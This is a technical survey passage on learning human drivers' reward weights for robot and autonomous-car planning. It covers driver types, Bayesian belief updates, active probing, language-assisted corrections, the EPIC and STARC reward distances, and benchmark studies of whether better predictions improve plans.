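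ReWAM, by Ma and colleagues, is a world action model, which predicts how a scene will develop and chooses the car's actions within the same network. Ma and colleagues object that existing models treat other road users as part of the scene, even though these people make their own decisions. In ReWAM, one network proposes the car's path and another proposes a path for each of up to ten road users within 80 metres. The networks then revise each path in response to the other paths from the previous round, and repeat this a few times. This procedure, which game theorists call level-k reasoning, uses a fixed number of rounds instead of searching for an equilibrium.

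ReWAM scored 90.6 on NAVSIM, a benchmark of 12,146 recorded driving scenes that rates planners from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The model it was built on scored 89.1. ReWAM's lead was 4.6 points in the 553 scenes with the most intense interaction. In scenes with weak, medium or strong interaction, its lead ranged from 0.6 to 1.9 points and didn't rise steadily with the amount of interaction. ReWAM scored 0.6 points higher with four rounds of reasoning than with one, and a fifth round didn't raise the score further.

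These scores show that ReWAM plans well in recorded situations. The benchmark doesn't test whether drivers would respond to the robot as ReWAM predicts, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

A network that learns responses directly can reproduce habits that no simple reward explains. It also handles many road users at once, without the robot having to solve a separate optimisation for each. But without θ, the designer has no weights to inspect and no estimate of the driver's cost to put into a courtesy term or test against a bound such as 2δ. The planner also can't predict the driver's response to an unfamiliar manoeuvre from what she wants. Ma and colleagues note that the learned responses substitute for best responses only within the range of behaviour in the demonstrations.

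A planner that relies on recorded responses can also get cause and effect wrong. Suppose the people in the recordings merged only after the driver beside them had begun to slow down. Nearly every recorded merge would be followed by yielding, and a network could learn that merging makes people yield 95 percent of the time. If a robot merged without waiting for the driver to slow down, people might yield only 75 percent of the time. The threshold in the merging decision lies between those two figures. A reward model that leaves out the early braking can make the same mistake, but its assumption about how the robot's action changes the driver's choice is explicit, so an engineer can check it.

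## Adapting the estimate to types and individuals

A robot that could tell cautious drivers from bold ones would gain 0.35 per encounter in the merging decision. To gain anything, it needs a set of driver types, which an analyst can estimate from recordings in advance, and a way to infer the type of the driver in the next lane from her behavior.

### Finding types in the demonstrations

If the analyst knew each driver's type, she could fit a separate θ to each group. If she knew the θ of each type, she could sort the drivers. She knows neither, so the usual method alternates between the two tasks. Babes and colleagues brought this procedure, which statisticians call expectation maximisation, to IRL in 2011:

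1. Guess a θ for each type and the share of people who belong to it.
2. For each person, calculate the probability that she belongs to each type. It is proportional to the type's share times the probability of all her recorded choices under that type's θ.
3. Refit each type's θ to everyone's choices, weighting each person by her probability of belonging to the type. Update the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

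The result is a mixture, which lists the types and their shares. The search can end at a poor solution, so the analyst should run it from several starting points.

Sorting people into types takes much less data than fitting weights to each person. Ten merges are far too few to estimate one driver's θ, but they can be enough to classify her if the analyst already has good weights for the cautious and bold halves of the population. Suppose she yields in all ten merges, five at a delay of 1 second and five at 2 seconds. A cautious driver does this 72 percent of the time and a bold one 2 percent, so the probability that she is cautious is 98 percent. If she had refused to yield in two of the 2-second merges, that probability would be 14 percent.

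In 2012, Choi and Kim removed the need to choose the number of types in advance by using a prior that allows any number of groups. A new demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant that the analyst sets. For example, if two groups contain 12 and 8 demonstrations and the constant is 1, the next demonstration has a 1 in 21 chance of starting a third group, before accounting for how well each θ explains it. However, the number of groups tends to grow with the dataset, and a new group may reflect a missing feature instead of a new type of person.

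Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tested the use of types on an assembly task in which a person placed screws in three positions and a robot drilled them. To find out how people wanted the robot to behave, the researchers had 18 participants swap roles with it and each do the drilling in three demonstrations. The fitted θ therefore describes what a person wants the robot to do rather than how the person does their own part.

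The software grouped the 54 demonstrations by which action tended to follow which. It compared groupings of two to ten types, with a penalty for each extra type, and selected two. "Safe" participants wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, while "efficient" ones wanted the robot to drill each screw straight away. The researchers then fitted a reward to each type with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, averaging the weights from the later rounds to get a single θ. When they left out each participant in turn and classified that person from their own demonstrations, the result agreed with an expert's labels 96.5 percent of the time, which they attribute to how clearly the two types differed. The comparison started at two types, so it couldn't have shown that one was enough.

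Nikolaidis and colleagues compared their type-based planner with one that had learned only from the person's own three demonstrations, using simulated people who sometimes placed a screw at random. Without random placements, the two planners did about equally well. As random placements became more common, only the individual model did worse. Three demonstrations cover only a few of the situations that can arise, and demonstrations from other people of the same type cover the rest. But the real participants mostly placed the screws in the order they had demonstrated, so this advantage appeared only in simulation.

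Sorting by behaviour before fitting any reward worked because everyone faced the same task. On a road, it could split drivers with the same θ into two types, because those who happened to face only short delays yield more often than those who faced long ones. Expectation maximisation avoids this by scoring each θ on how well it explains a driver's choices in the situations she faced.

### Sharing some weights and not others

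Types treat everyone in a group as identical. A hierarchical model gives each person her own θ but assumes that these values vary around a population average, usually in a bell curve. It estimates the average, the spread and the individual values together. For a single weight, the result for one person is a compromise:

her estimate = k × (estimate from her own choices) + (1 − k) × (population average)

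k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the weight across people, and s is the standard error of the estimate from her own choices. The fewer choices she has made, the more the model pulls her estimate towards the average.

In the merging example, θ_close is 5.50 for the cautious half and 2.76 for the bold half, so τ is 1.37. With ten merges per driver, s is about 3.2 and k is 0.16, so the personal estimate hardly moves from the average. Each driver would need more than 50 merges for k to reach one half.

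The analyst needs much less data if people differ in only one weight. The two halves have the same θ_delay, so the analyst can estimate it from everyone's merges and use each driver's own merges only for θ_close. For a driver who yields at the average rates, s then falls to about 0.85 and k rises to 0.72, because most of the uncertainty came from separating two weights with ten choices. But if drivers do differ in patience, the estimate of θ_close will wrongly include that difference. A bell curve is also the wrong shape for a population with two distinct halves, since it pulls the estimates for both towards an average of 4.13, which is not the true value for either half.

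Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, divided the weights in a similar way for cars at junctions without traffic lights. All drivers share four weights, for reaching the destination, smoothness, speed and safety. Each driver also has an individual number that multiplies the safety term, and a low number means an aggressive driver. A neural network estimates this number from the map, the driver's destination and one second of the cars' past movement.

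The safety penalty between two cars is the same for both drivers, so the game between them has a potential, a single quantity that falls whenever any driver improves her own plan. The game still has a potential when drivers weigh safety differently. The software can improve each driver's plan in turn, and Chen and colleagues prove that this leads to an equilibrium under standard assumptions.

They tested the method on recorded traffic at two American junctions, planning 3 seconds ahead. Individual weights helped, but not very much. Removing them raised the average error from 0.25 to 0.26 metres at one junction and from 0.26 to 0.28 at the other. The error at the end of the 3 seconds rose more, from 0.37 to 0.41 metres and from 0.37 to 0.47. Removing the information about other cars had a larger effect, raising the average errors to 0.42 and 0.36 metres.

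The meaning of the fitted weights is also unclear. All four shared weights stayed within 2 percent of 1, where the search started. The researchers attribute this to having already scaled the terms to balance one another. The neural network may also account for most of the fit, in which case the data may provide little information about the weights. The individual numbers were high mostly for slow cars, and one second of driving can't distinguish a cautious driver from one who is slowing down for a queue. A better test would estimate the number for the same driver at two junctions and check whether it stays the same.

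### Updating the belief during an encounter

Once the robot has a list of types, it can hold a belief, a probability for each θ that the person might have. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every action it observes, as Bayesian IRL does with recordings:

new belief(θ) ∝ old belief(θ) × P(action | situation, θ)

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the driver in the next lane is cautious or bold. At a delay of 2 seconds, cautious drivers yield 95 percent of the time and bold drivers 55 percent, so the robot predicts 75 percent. It then sees her yield to another car, at a cost of 2 seconds. The probability that she is cautious rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 63 percent, and the predicted chance that she will yield next time rises to

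0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.55 = 80 percent

This is still below the 83 percent at which merging becomes worthwhile. If she yields a second time, the robot puts the probability that she is cautious at 75 percent and the probability that she will yield again at 85 percent, so it merges.

A refusal changes the belief much more, because cautious drivers hardly ever refuse. If she had refused the first time, the probability that she is cautious would have dropped to 10 percent, and the predicted probability that she yields would have dropped to 59 percent. She would then have to yield six times in a row before the robot merged, since bold drivers also yield more often than not and yielding is therefore only weak evidence of caution.

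Each decision counts once in this calculation. A robot that processes ten camera frames a second could easily treat one second of braking as ten separate decisions to yield. It would then assign a 99.6 percent probability to the driver being cautious, when the evidence supports only 63 percent.

Nikolaidis and colleagues demonstrated this kind of updating on a second task, in which a robot held a large box while a worker refinished two of its sides. Recordings of six people had produced two types of worker, those who start on the left and those who start on the right. In the demonstration, the worker first walked to the right. The robot's belief shifted towards "right", but not far enough for it to act. When he turned to the left, the belief reversed and the robot presented the left side.

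Most of these methods assume that a person's type stays constant. After a driver has yielded ten times in a row, a robot that assumes this is so sure she is cautious that a refusal only lowers its predicted chance of her yielding to 94 percent, and it merges again. That is a mistake if she has just lost patience or picked up her phone. The designer can instead assume that a driver may switch type between encounters. With a 10 percent chance of switching each time, the prediction levels off at about 87 percent however often she yields, and a single refusal lowers it to 69 percent. This makes the robot less certain about steady drivers but helps it notice when a driver changes.

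### Probing

The robot in the example had to wait for another car to test the driver. It could also test her itself, for example by drifting towards her lane to see whether she slows down. Sadigh and colleagues built a planner that does this. At each step it maximises

H(old belief) − H(new belief) + λ × (task reward)

where H is the entropy of the belief, which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. The first two terms are the information gain. The task reward includes avoiding collisions, and the researchers chose λ by experiment. For each candidate plan, the software predicts how each type of driver would respond, updates the belief as if it had seen that response, and averages the remaining entropy over the types. The planner therefore prefers actions to which different types respond differently.

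In the merging example, the information from one decision depends on the delay. The last column of the table gives its value to a robot that will later consider a 2-second merge ahead of the same driver, before subtracting the cost of the test:

| Delay in the observed decision | Cautious drivers yield | Bold drivers yield | Information gain (bits) | Value for the later merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
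| 1 second | 99% | 81% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 95% | 55% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 84% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 seconds | 59% | 9% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

A single observation at 1 or 2 seconds doesn't help here, because the robot will wait whatever the driver does. A 3-second delay gives the most information, but a 4-second delay is more useful because the robot can be more confident that a driver who yields then is cautious. Information gain is only a proxy for what the robot needs to know, so with a badly chosen λ the robot may annoy people to learn things that won't change its plans.

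Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner on attentive and distracted drivers in three situations, where the robot nudged into the driver's lane on a motorway, braked in front of her, or inched into a junction. They compared it with a passive robot that only avoided collisions and updated its belief about the driver's type from whatever it observed. With simulated drivers, the probing robot always ended with the more accurate belief, and the passive one sometimes settled on the wrong type.

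Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator, paying attention to the road in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. In both kinds of run, the probing robot again assigned more probability to the driver's true state than the passive one did. The paper's most prominent figures are average probabilities of "attentive" of 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, which compare the drivers rather than the robots. All the differences were significant at p < 0.0001, but with eight people this probably reflects many measurements from each drive. Sadigh and colleagues reported in 2018 that probing also made the robot more efficient.

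To create the types in this experiment, the researchers fitted one generic driver model by IRL and then lowered its collision-avoidance weights by hand to represent distraction, rather than using recordings of distracted people. The lowered weights describe someone who doesn't much mind crashing, whereas a driver looking at her phone minds as much as anyone but hasn't seen the other car. The two may behave alike for a second or so, but the distracted driver will brake hard when she looks up. A robot with a courtesy term would also give too little weight to her wish to avoid a crash.

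The model also assumed that each driver's state stayed constant during the encounter. The researchers point out that it may change, and that probing may cause the change, since a defensive driver could become more aggressive when a robot keeps testing her.

### Safety, consent and crowds

One safety objection to probing is that it is most dangerous with the people it is meant to identify. A distracted driver is the least likely to react when a car brakes in front of her, and the robot can't tell that she is distracted until after it has braked. The planner does adjust as it learns. In the simulator study, when the driver turned out to be distracted, the robot returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, and reversed out of the junction to make room. But its task reward only discourages collisions, and a large enough information gain could outweigh it. A hard rule that the robot must always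 be able to abort a probe, like the one for merging, would be safer.

A passenger can consent to ride in a car that probes other drivers, but those drivers aren't given the choice. Sadigh and colleagues say that they did not test whether people accept being probed and that people might not always react well.

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence on whether people find it acceptable when a robot acts to estimate their personality. Twenty people steered a figure through a simulated crowd without knowing that one of the other figures might be such a robot. Afterwards, 80 percent said that none of the other figures had behaved unacceptably. However, the researchers had made the robot less assertive than in their simulations, and the participants had signed a consent form for a paid study in which collisions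 had no consequences for them.

One method extends probing to groups. The robot holds a separate belief about each person it can see. These beliefs are about three personality traits that affect how people walk, not about reward weights. The robot plans to maximise the total information gain, so it tends to approach people it knows little about. A neural network predicts each person's movements, so the robot doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem for each of them. Planning one step takes 0.08 seconds with one person and 0.46 seconds with 30.

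In simulated crowds of up to 100, probing reduced the error in the estimated personalities by 29 percent on average. The advantage depended on how crowded the space was. In a ring-shaped corridor, probing reduced the error from 3.46 to 1.67 with one other person, but only from 2.13 to 1.85 with 100 people. People in a crowd constantly react to one another, so a robot can learn about them just by watching. This weakens the case for probing in dense crowds, where a mistake would also affect the most people.

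The results with real people were modest. The robot classified each of the 20 participants as aggressive or shy, and its classification matched a personality questionnaire for 14 of them (70 percent). Always guessing "aggressive" would have matched it for 11 (55 percent).

Privacy is also a concern, because the robot estimates personal traits of people who haven't asked for it, and Ji and colleagues hope eventually to use the method in diagnosing autism. They suggest that a robot could store only the proportion of each type in the crowd and delete the individual estimates. A car could similarly delete its estimate for a driver once she is out of sight, though it would have to start from even odds if it encountered her again.

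### Planning with a belief

A robot that is unsure of a driver's type has to average its predictions, or the rewards that follow from them, over the types. A common shortcut is to plan for the most likely type instead. After one yield, the robot is 63 percent sure that the driver is cautious. If it treats her as certainly cautious, it predicts that she will yield 95 percent of the time, and it merges. The correct prediction is 80 percent, so the robot loses 0.18 on average by merging. Averaging the weights leads to the same decision, since the average θ_close of 4.50 predicts 87 percent.

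Even this ignores that the robot will know more later. The complete formulation is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state, here the driver's type, is hidden. A robot that solved it would probe only when the information was worth more than the probe cost, as in the last column of the table above. Nobody can solve such problems exactly at realistic sizes, so it matters how far approximate solutions fall short of the optimal one.

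In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) measured this in simulation. A car had to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within a kilometre. The other drivers differed in eight settings of standard car-following and lane-changing models, such as desired speed, following gap and politeness. These settings correspond to θ, although they are not reward weights. The simulation ruled out crashes, so the researchers counted a run as unsafe if any car braked hard or went unusually slowly. They ran each planner 5,000 times at each of several trade-offs between safety and success.

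A planner that assumed every driver was normal usually reached the far lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another planner treated differences between drivers as new random noise at every step, as a pooled estimate does. It was safe but never succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Compared with these two, planning over a belief about the drivers typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

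The benefit of using a belief more thoroughly depended on how the drivers' settings were correlated. When the settings were independent, planning with the average driver was overconfident. A planner that averaged over the belief but assumed it would know everything after one step did better, and one that accounted for continuing uncertainty did better still. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all eight settings, the three planners did about equally well and came close to one that knew every driver's settings. If fast drivers also refuse to yield, the robot can learn what it needs from a driver's speed and has little reason to probe. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that a wrong assumption about this correlation did not severely reduce performance, but their simulated drivers followed the same kind of model that the planner used.

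In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) rely on such a correlation without stating it as an assumption. Their system has no explicit types or rewards. A neural network learns to compress each driver's recent path into two numbers by reconstructing the path from them, and a second network uses the numbers to decide when to turn into traffic. In simulation, this outperformed earlier methods, one of which needed a label for each driver's style. But the recordings that trained the first network contained no turning car, so the two numbers can only reflect how fast and how closely people follow one another. They help with turning because the simulated drivers who keep short gaps are also the ones who never yield, a pattern that may be less consistent among real drivers.

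### When no type fits

Bayes' rule compares only the types on the list, so the estimate will settle on the type that fits best even if none of them describes the person. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues addressed this by keeping θ fixed and having the robot update a belief about β instead. When someone's actions look irrational under θ, the robot treats this as evidence that its model is failing and lowers β. Its predictions then spread over a wider range of movements, and the planner leaves more room. The researchers demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around a walking person.

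Suppose the robot has only the cautious drivers' weights. It assigns a 90 percent chance that they describe the driver in front of it (β = 1) and a 10 percent chance that they are useless (β = 0). For a delay of 2 seconds, it predicts that she will yield with probability 0.91. If she refuses, the two possibilities become almost equally likely and the prediction falls to 0.71, so the robot stops merging ahead of her. With β fixed at 1, it would keep predicting 0.95 no matter how often she refused.

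Lowering β makes the robot's predictions less certain but adds no information about what the person will do. At a delay of 3 seconds, bold drivers yield 25 percent of the time, but the cautious weights never predict less than 50 percent, however low β is. A robot that regularly meets bold drivers needs a type for them. Updating β is better suited to people and situations that nobody thought to include, such as a pedestrian who walks around a puddle that the robot can't see.

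### Corrections and spoken explanations

The methods so far infer what strangers will do. A passenger or co-worker can also tell the robot that it is doing something wrong, which helps it to learn its own objective. In a method that Bajcsy and colleagues introduced in 2017, a person pushes a robot arm or turns the wheel, and the robot treats the push as a noisily rational choice of a better path. Large corrections take effort, so the model also includes a penalty for them. With a bell-curve prior around the current weights, the update is

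new θ = old θ + Σ × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path)

where Σ is the variance of the prior and sets how far one correction can move the weights.

A push usually changes several features at once. A passenger who steers away from a traffic cone also leaves the centre of the lane, and the robot concludes that she cares more about cones and less about lanes. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, resolve this by letting her explain. When she says "stay away from the cones", one call to a language model picks out the features she means. A second call estimates how much each weight should change, μ, and how confident that estimate is. For each feature, the update becomes

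new θ = old θ + (σ² × feature change + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here σ² is small when the language model is confident, and Λ is large for features she didn't mention, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

For example, suppose the push changes the cone feature by 1 and the lane feature by −0.5, and that Λ is 1 for cones and 100 for lanes. The language model outputs a suggested increase of 2 for the cone weight. If its confidence is high (σ² = 0.25), the weight rises by 1.8. If its confidence is low (σ² = 4), the weight rises by 1.2, closer to the 1.0 that the push alone would give. With no suggested change for lanes and σ² = 4, the lane weight falls by 0.005 instead of 0.5.

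In a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, the combined method had an error of 0.08 in the learned weights, compared with 0.59 for corrections alone. But a version that used only the language model's estimates did about as well in simulation, and also in a pilot with 12 expert users of a robot arm. (The language model could still see which features the push had changed.)

Fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, and the method that combined both inputs learned significantly better weights than either language or steering alone. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the combined method avoided the wrong update that steering alone would have caused. Participants preferred the combined method and found it easier to understand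 than steering alone, though not significantly easier to use.

The system took roughly 3 to 6 seconds to record, transcribe and interpret each remark, which is too slow to help during a merge but fast enough to change how the car handles the next one. To measure the error, Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to teach. The study therefore doesn't test whether passengers can use corrections to reach a style they like but can't demonstrate. The students who preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did would need to do this.

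## Checking whether the estimate helps the robot

QuickLAP could measure the error in its learned weights because it set the true weights itself. Engineers don't know a real driver's true weights, so they have to judge an estimate indirectly. The available measures often disagree, partly because the accuracy of an estimate doesn't determine whether the robot makes the right decision.

### When a prediction error matters

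In the merging decision, the robot should merge only if the driver yields more than 83 percent of the time. A prediction error does harm only if it puts the robot on the wrong side of that threshold:

| True yielding rate | Predicted rate | Decision | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | Waits, correctly | 0 |
| 80% | 85% | Merges, wrongly | 0.2 |
| 90% | 80% | Waits, wrongly | 0.4 |

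The first prediction is the least accurate of the three, and it is the only one that costs nothing.

The last column shows the regret, which is the expected reward of the best plan minus that of the plan the robot chose, given how the driver really behaves. Regret is close to what a designer cares about, but it depends on the rest of the robot. If the robot has the escape route from the earlier example, the threshold drops to 33 percent and all three predictions lead to the right decision. Low regret in one set of conditions also doesn't guarantee low regret in others. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify even small disagreements between the learned and true rewards, so bounding the loss requires knowing something about where the robot will operate.

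### Comparing weights and rewards

In a simulation, the analyst knows the true θ and can easily calculate its distance from the estimate, but this distance is misleading. The weights θ_close = 6.6 and θ_delay = 2.2 are far from the pooled weights of 3.3 and 1.1, yet both pairs rank every option identically. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank all behaviours in opposite orders, if both are tiny and have opposite signs.

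Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

The average E is over states S and S′ and actions A, which the analyst draws independently from fixed distributions. Raising a state's potential lowers the reward for leaving it, but it lowers the average that the formula subtracts for that state by the same amount, so the shaping cancels. The distance is then

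√((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards score 0.71, so a distance of 0.5 is not halfway to useless, as it might seem, but a good deal worse.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, even under new transition rules, as long as the chosen transitions cover what the robot will do. They used a reward called Mirage to show why coverage matters. In a maze, Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's paths, which never go near that spot, and 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random paths. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared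 with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects to EPIC's broad coverage because it means evaluating a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. Skalse and colleagues propose STARC, a family of distances that takes the transition rule into account. A small STARC distance guarantees a low worst-case regret, and a large one guarantees that some regret is possible. They show that EPIC guarantees neither under their definition of regret.

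However, those guarantees hold only for the transition rule used in the calculation. In the two-step merge, the two rewards have a STARC distance of practically zero under the recorded traffic, but they predict different behaviour once the robot starts to back off. If the robot will change how traffic responds, EPIC with broad coverage seems the safer check.

Both distances ignore scale, which is a more basic limitation when θ is used for prediction, though it is right for a robot that will only maximise the reward. The EPIC distance between the pooled weights and their double is zero, but doubling them raises the predicted yielding rate at a delay of 2 seconds from 75 to 90 percent, so the robot merges when it should wait and loses 0.5.

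To check rewards estimated for real people, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a result is more likely to be correct if several methods produce it. This works less well if all the methods share a wrong assumption, such as noisily rational choice.

### Predicting recorded behaviour

The likelihood of unseen choices can be measured without knowing the true reward, and it responds to the scale of the weights. It is the natural measure for an estimate that will be used for prediction. But it weights errors by their size in probability, not by their consequences. In the table above, predicting 60 percent instead of 75 is harmless but adds 0.050 to the log loss, while predicting 85 instead of 80 adds only 0.009. An engineer who chose models by likelihood would therefore work on the harmless error first.

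Trajectory error, the distance between predicted and real positions, is easier to picture but can hide serious mistakes. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, give the example of a predicted path that hits a car in the next lane but may lie only a metre or so from the path the driver took, so the error looks small. They recommend checking first whether the model chooses the right manoeuvre, and then how it carries the manoeuvre out, using measures such as the time gap to the car in front.

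They applied this procedure to a copy of the driver model in Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner. Drones had recorded 5,581 single lane changes to the left on German motorways, and the researchers fitted a separate θ to each one. In 2,302 cases the fit failed, mostly, it seems, because the search tried to reward drivers for deviating from their preferred speed. The researchers put the other 3,279 simulated drivers back into the situations they had learned from and told them exactly how the surrounding cars would move. Every real driver had changed lanes safely. The simulated ones did the following:

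| Behaviour | Share of simulated drivers |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even those that changed lanes did so later than people, with less time left before they would have hit the car in front.

This result is damaging for the model because the conditions favoured it, but the weights may not be the cause. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, about 6 metres at motorway speed. A driver with good weights could easily crash if she planned only that far ahead. The researchers also used each driver's highest recorded speed as her preferred speed, which could explain many of the failed fits.

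A model can also predict well on recordings but work badly on a robot, because the robot's predictions affect how it drives and therefore how other people respond. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* with eight prediction methods, none based on IRL, and two planners in a simulator with reactive traffic. They scored driving by safety, comfort and efficiency. The average trajectory error on recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score, but the same kind of error measured while the robot was driving had a strong one. They estimated that the change in how others behave accounted for 77 percent of the discrepancy between error on recordings and driving score with the simpler planner, and 70 percent with the more sophisticated one.

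Computation speed also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time, the best predictor was a constant-velocity model of every road user, which takes a millisecond to compute. A small neural network did better only when the researchers slowed the simulation thirtyfold. Computation time may therefore also be a problem for planners that solve the driver's optimisation problem again for every candidate plan.

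### Tests with people

Closed-loop tests with people give the most direct evidence, but Siebinga and colleagues point out that people in a simple driving simulator may not yield as they would on a road, because they feel no motion and run no risk. Realistic simulators reduce this problem but are expensive, and testing an unproven planner in real traffic may be unsafe. A good result also doesn't show that the estimate of θ was responsible, because a separate safety rule, as in the mobility-vehicle study, may have prevented the collisions that a bad estimate would have caused.

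To find out what the estimate contributes, researchers need to keep the robot's goal and the traffic the same and change only the model of the human. So far they have mostly done this with simulated people.

### Three ways to plan around a driver

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of robot driver. One estimated the person's θ by IRL and planned around her best response. Another used a neural network to predict her actions from the recent past and the robot's plan, without assuming she had a goal. The third used model-free learning: it had no model of her and learned by trial and error which actions earned the most reward.

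The robot started in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a simulated human driver, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes in front of it. The best plan was to merge into the left lane ahead of her, relying on her to make room. A robot that didn't expect her to react would let her pass first and lose time. At first, the simulated driver matched the reward-based planner's assumptions exactly: her reward function used the same features, she chose her best response and she knew the robot's plan.

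Both planners with a human model first learned from data in which the person drove alone. The reward-based planner merged ahead of her from the start, and it improved with recordings of her driving near a robot that kept a constant speed. The neural network's results depended on what further data it received:

- With the same recordings, it did not improve. The person had reacted only mildly to the robot in them, and the network couldn't extrapolate to a merge.
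- With data from the robot's own driving, it did not improve either. The robot expected no reaction, so it never tried to merge and never found out that she would make room.
- With additional data from a robot that already drove optimally, it caught up with the reward-based planner, but it needed about ten times as much data.

Model-free learning used several orders of magnitude more data than the other methods and still performed far worse, partly because it had to learn how cars move, while the planners started with a model of that motion.

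Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated human in eight ways that broke the planner's assumptions. Some of the new drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or swerved as soon as the robot turned slightly towards their lane. Others cared about different things, had weaker steering and brakes, or panicked and stopped when a car came close behind. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot.

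The reward-based planner did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough well-chosen data, the neural network matched it in most cases but never surpassed it. The reward model's advantage did not come from better predictions. With the aggressive driver, it wrongly predicted that she would slow down, so the robot merged. Merging was a mistake over the few steps the planner considered, but it helped the robot later in the run, so the wrong prediction happened to compensate for the short planning horizon.

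When the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the reward-based planner usually transferred better. Some of this was again luck, because several of the altered drivers were slower and so easier to merge ahead of.

The experiment supports using a reward model when data are scarce, but it is weaker evidence that estimating θ accurately helps. Data from someone driving alone contain no information about how much she minds being close to other cars. The reward-based planner's early advantage therefore came from the designer's decision to include a collision-avoidance feature and from whatever positive weight the fit happened to give it.

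The result also depends on the task. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a driver to make her move out of the way, and almost every wrong prediction still led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues designed the new task so that the robot's plan would depend on how well it predicted her reaction. They expect that in other settings, a neural network with enough data would usually outperform a reward model.

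### Do better predictions lead to better plans?

Later researchers tested this by giving planners the correct answer. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, took several planners that combine prediction and planning and replaced their predictions with what the other road users would really do. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic that scores driving from 0 to 100. One of the planners, DTPP, predicts how others will respond to each candidate plan and scores the result with a cost function learned by IRL. In simulations where other cars react, its scores were:

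| Predictions | 1,118 mostly routine scenes | 80 difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| Perfect | 64.0 | 25.1 |
| None | 54.8 | 21.7 |

Some prediction clearly helped, but perfect predictions lowered DTPP's score. DTPP collided less in the difficult scenes, so it must have lost points elsewhere. The other learned planners gained at most 1.4 points from perfect predictions in the routine scenes and lost points in the difficult ones.

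DTPP's cost weights may have been tuned to its own imperfect predictions and partly corrected for them, which would explain its result. If so, the weights and predictions have to be tested together, because improving one can make the other wrong. This is speculation, and Distelzweig and colleagues deliberately don't attribute the result to any single component.

Giving the robot more manoeuvres to choose from produced a much larger improvement. No estimate of θ can help if the robot never considers the right manoeuvre. A simple planner that assumes constant velocities and mostly follows its lane scored 41.9 on the difficult scenes, but it scored 63.7 with 60 candidate paths that included lane changes.

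*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about prediction. Its experiments replaced wrong predictions inside neural driving models with correct ones, and the models often changed their route or speed to give a safer plan. However, the reduction in collisions was in the models' internal representations, which is weaker evidence than fewer collisions in traffic. The same models detected the critical vehicle too late in near-collisions. Together, the two studies suggest that better predictions can help, but only if the planner uses them well.

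### How much the weights matter

The best evidence on changing a planner's weights comes from BIBeR, a planner that doesn't use IRL (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Driving is a Game*). BIBeR starts with 128 candidate paths for the robot and five for each nearby car. It repeatedly adjusts the probability of each path according to how well it fits with everyone else's likely paths. The reward has terms for collisions, closeness, progress and comfort, and the researchers set the weights by hand.

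On a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, changing the weights had only a minor effect on the driving score. Removing a whole term lowered the score noticeably, and removing the progress term did the most harm. Removing the collision terms hurt more in scenes that required a lane change in traffic than it did elsewhere. The order of the calculation, which reflects an assumption about who leads, mattered more than the exact weights. When the robot adjusted its plan after the other cars instead of before them, it mostly gave way to them and its score dropped significantly.

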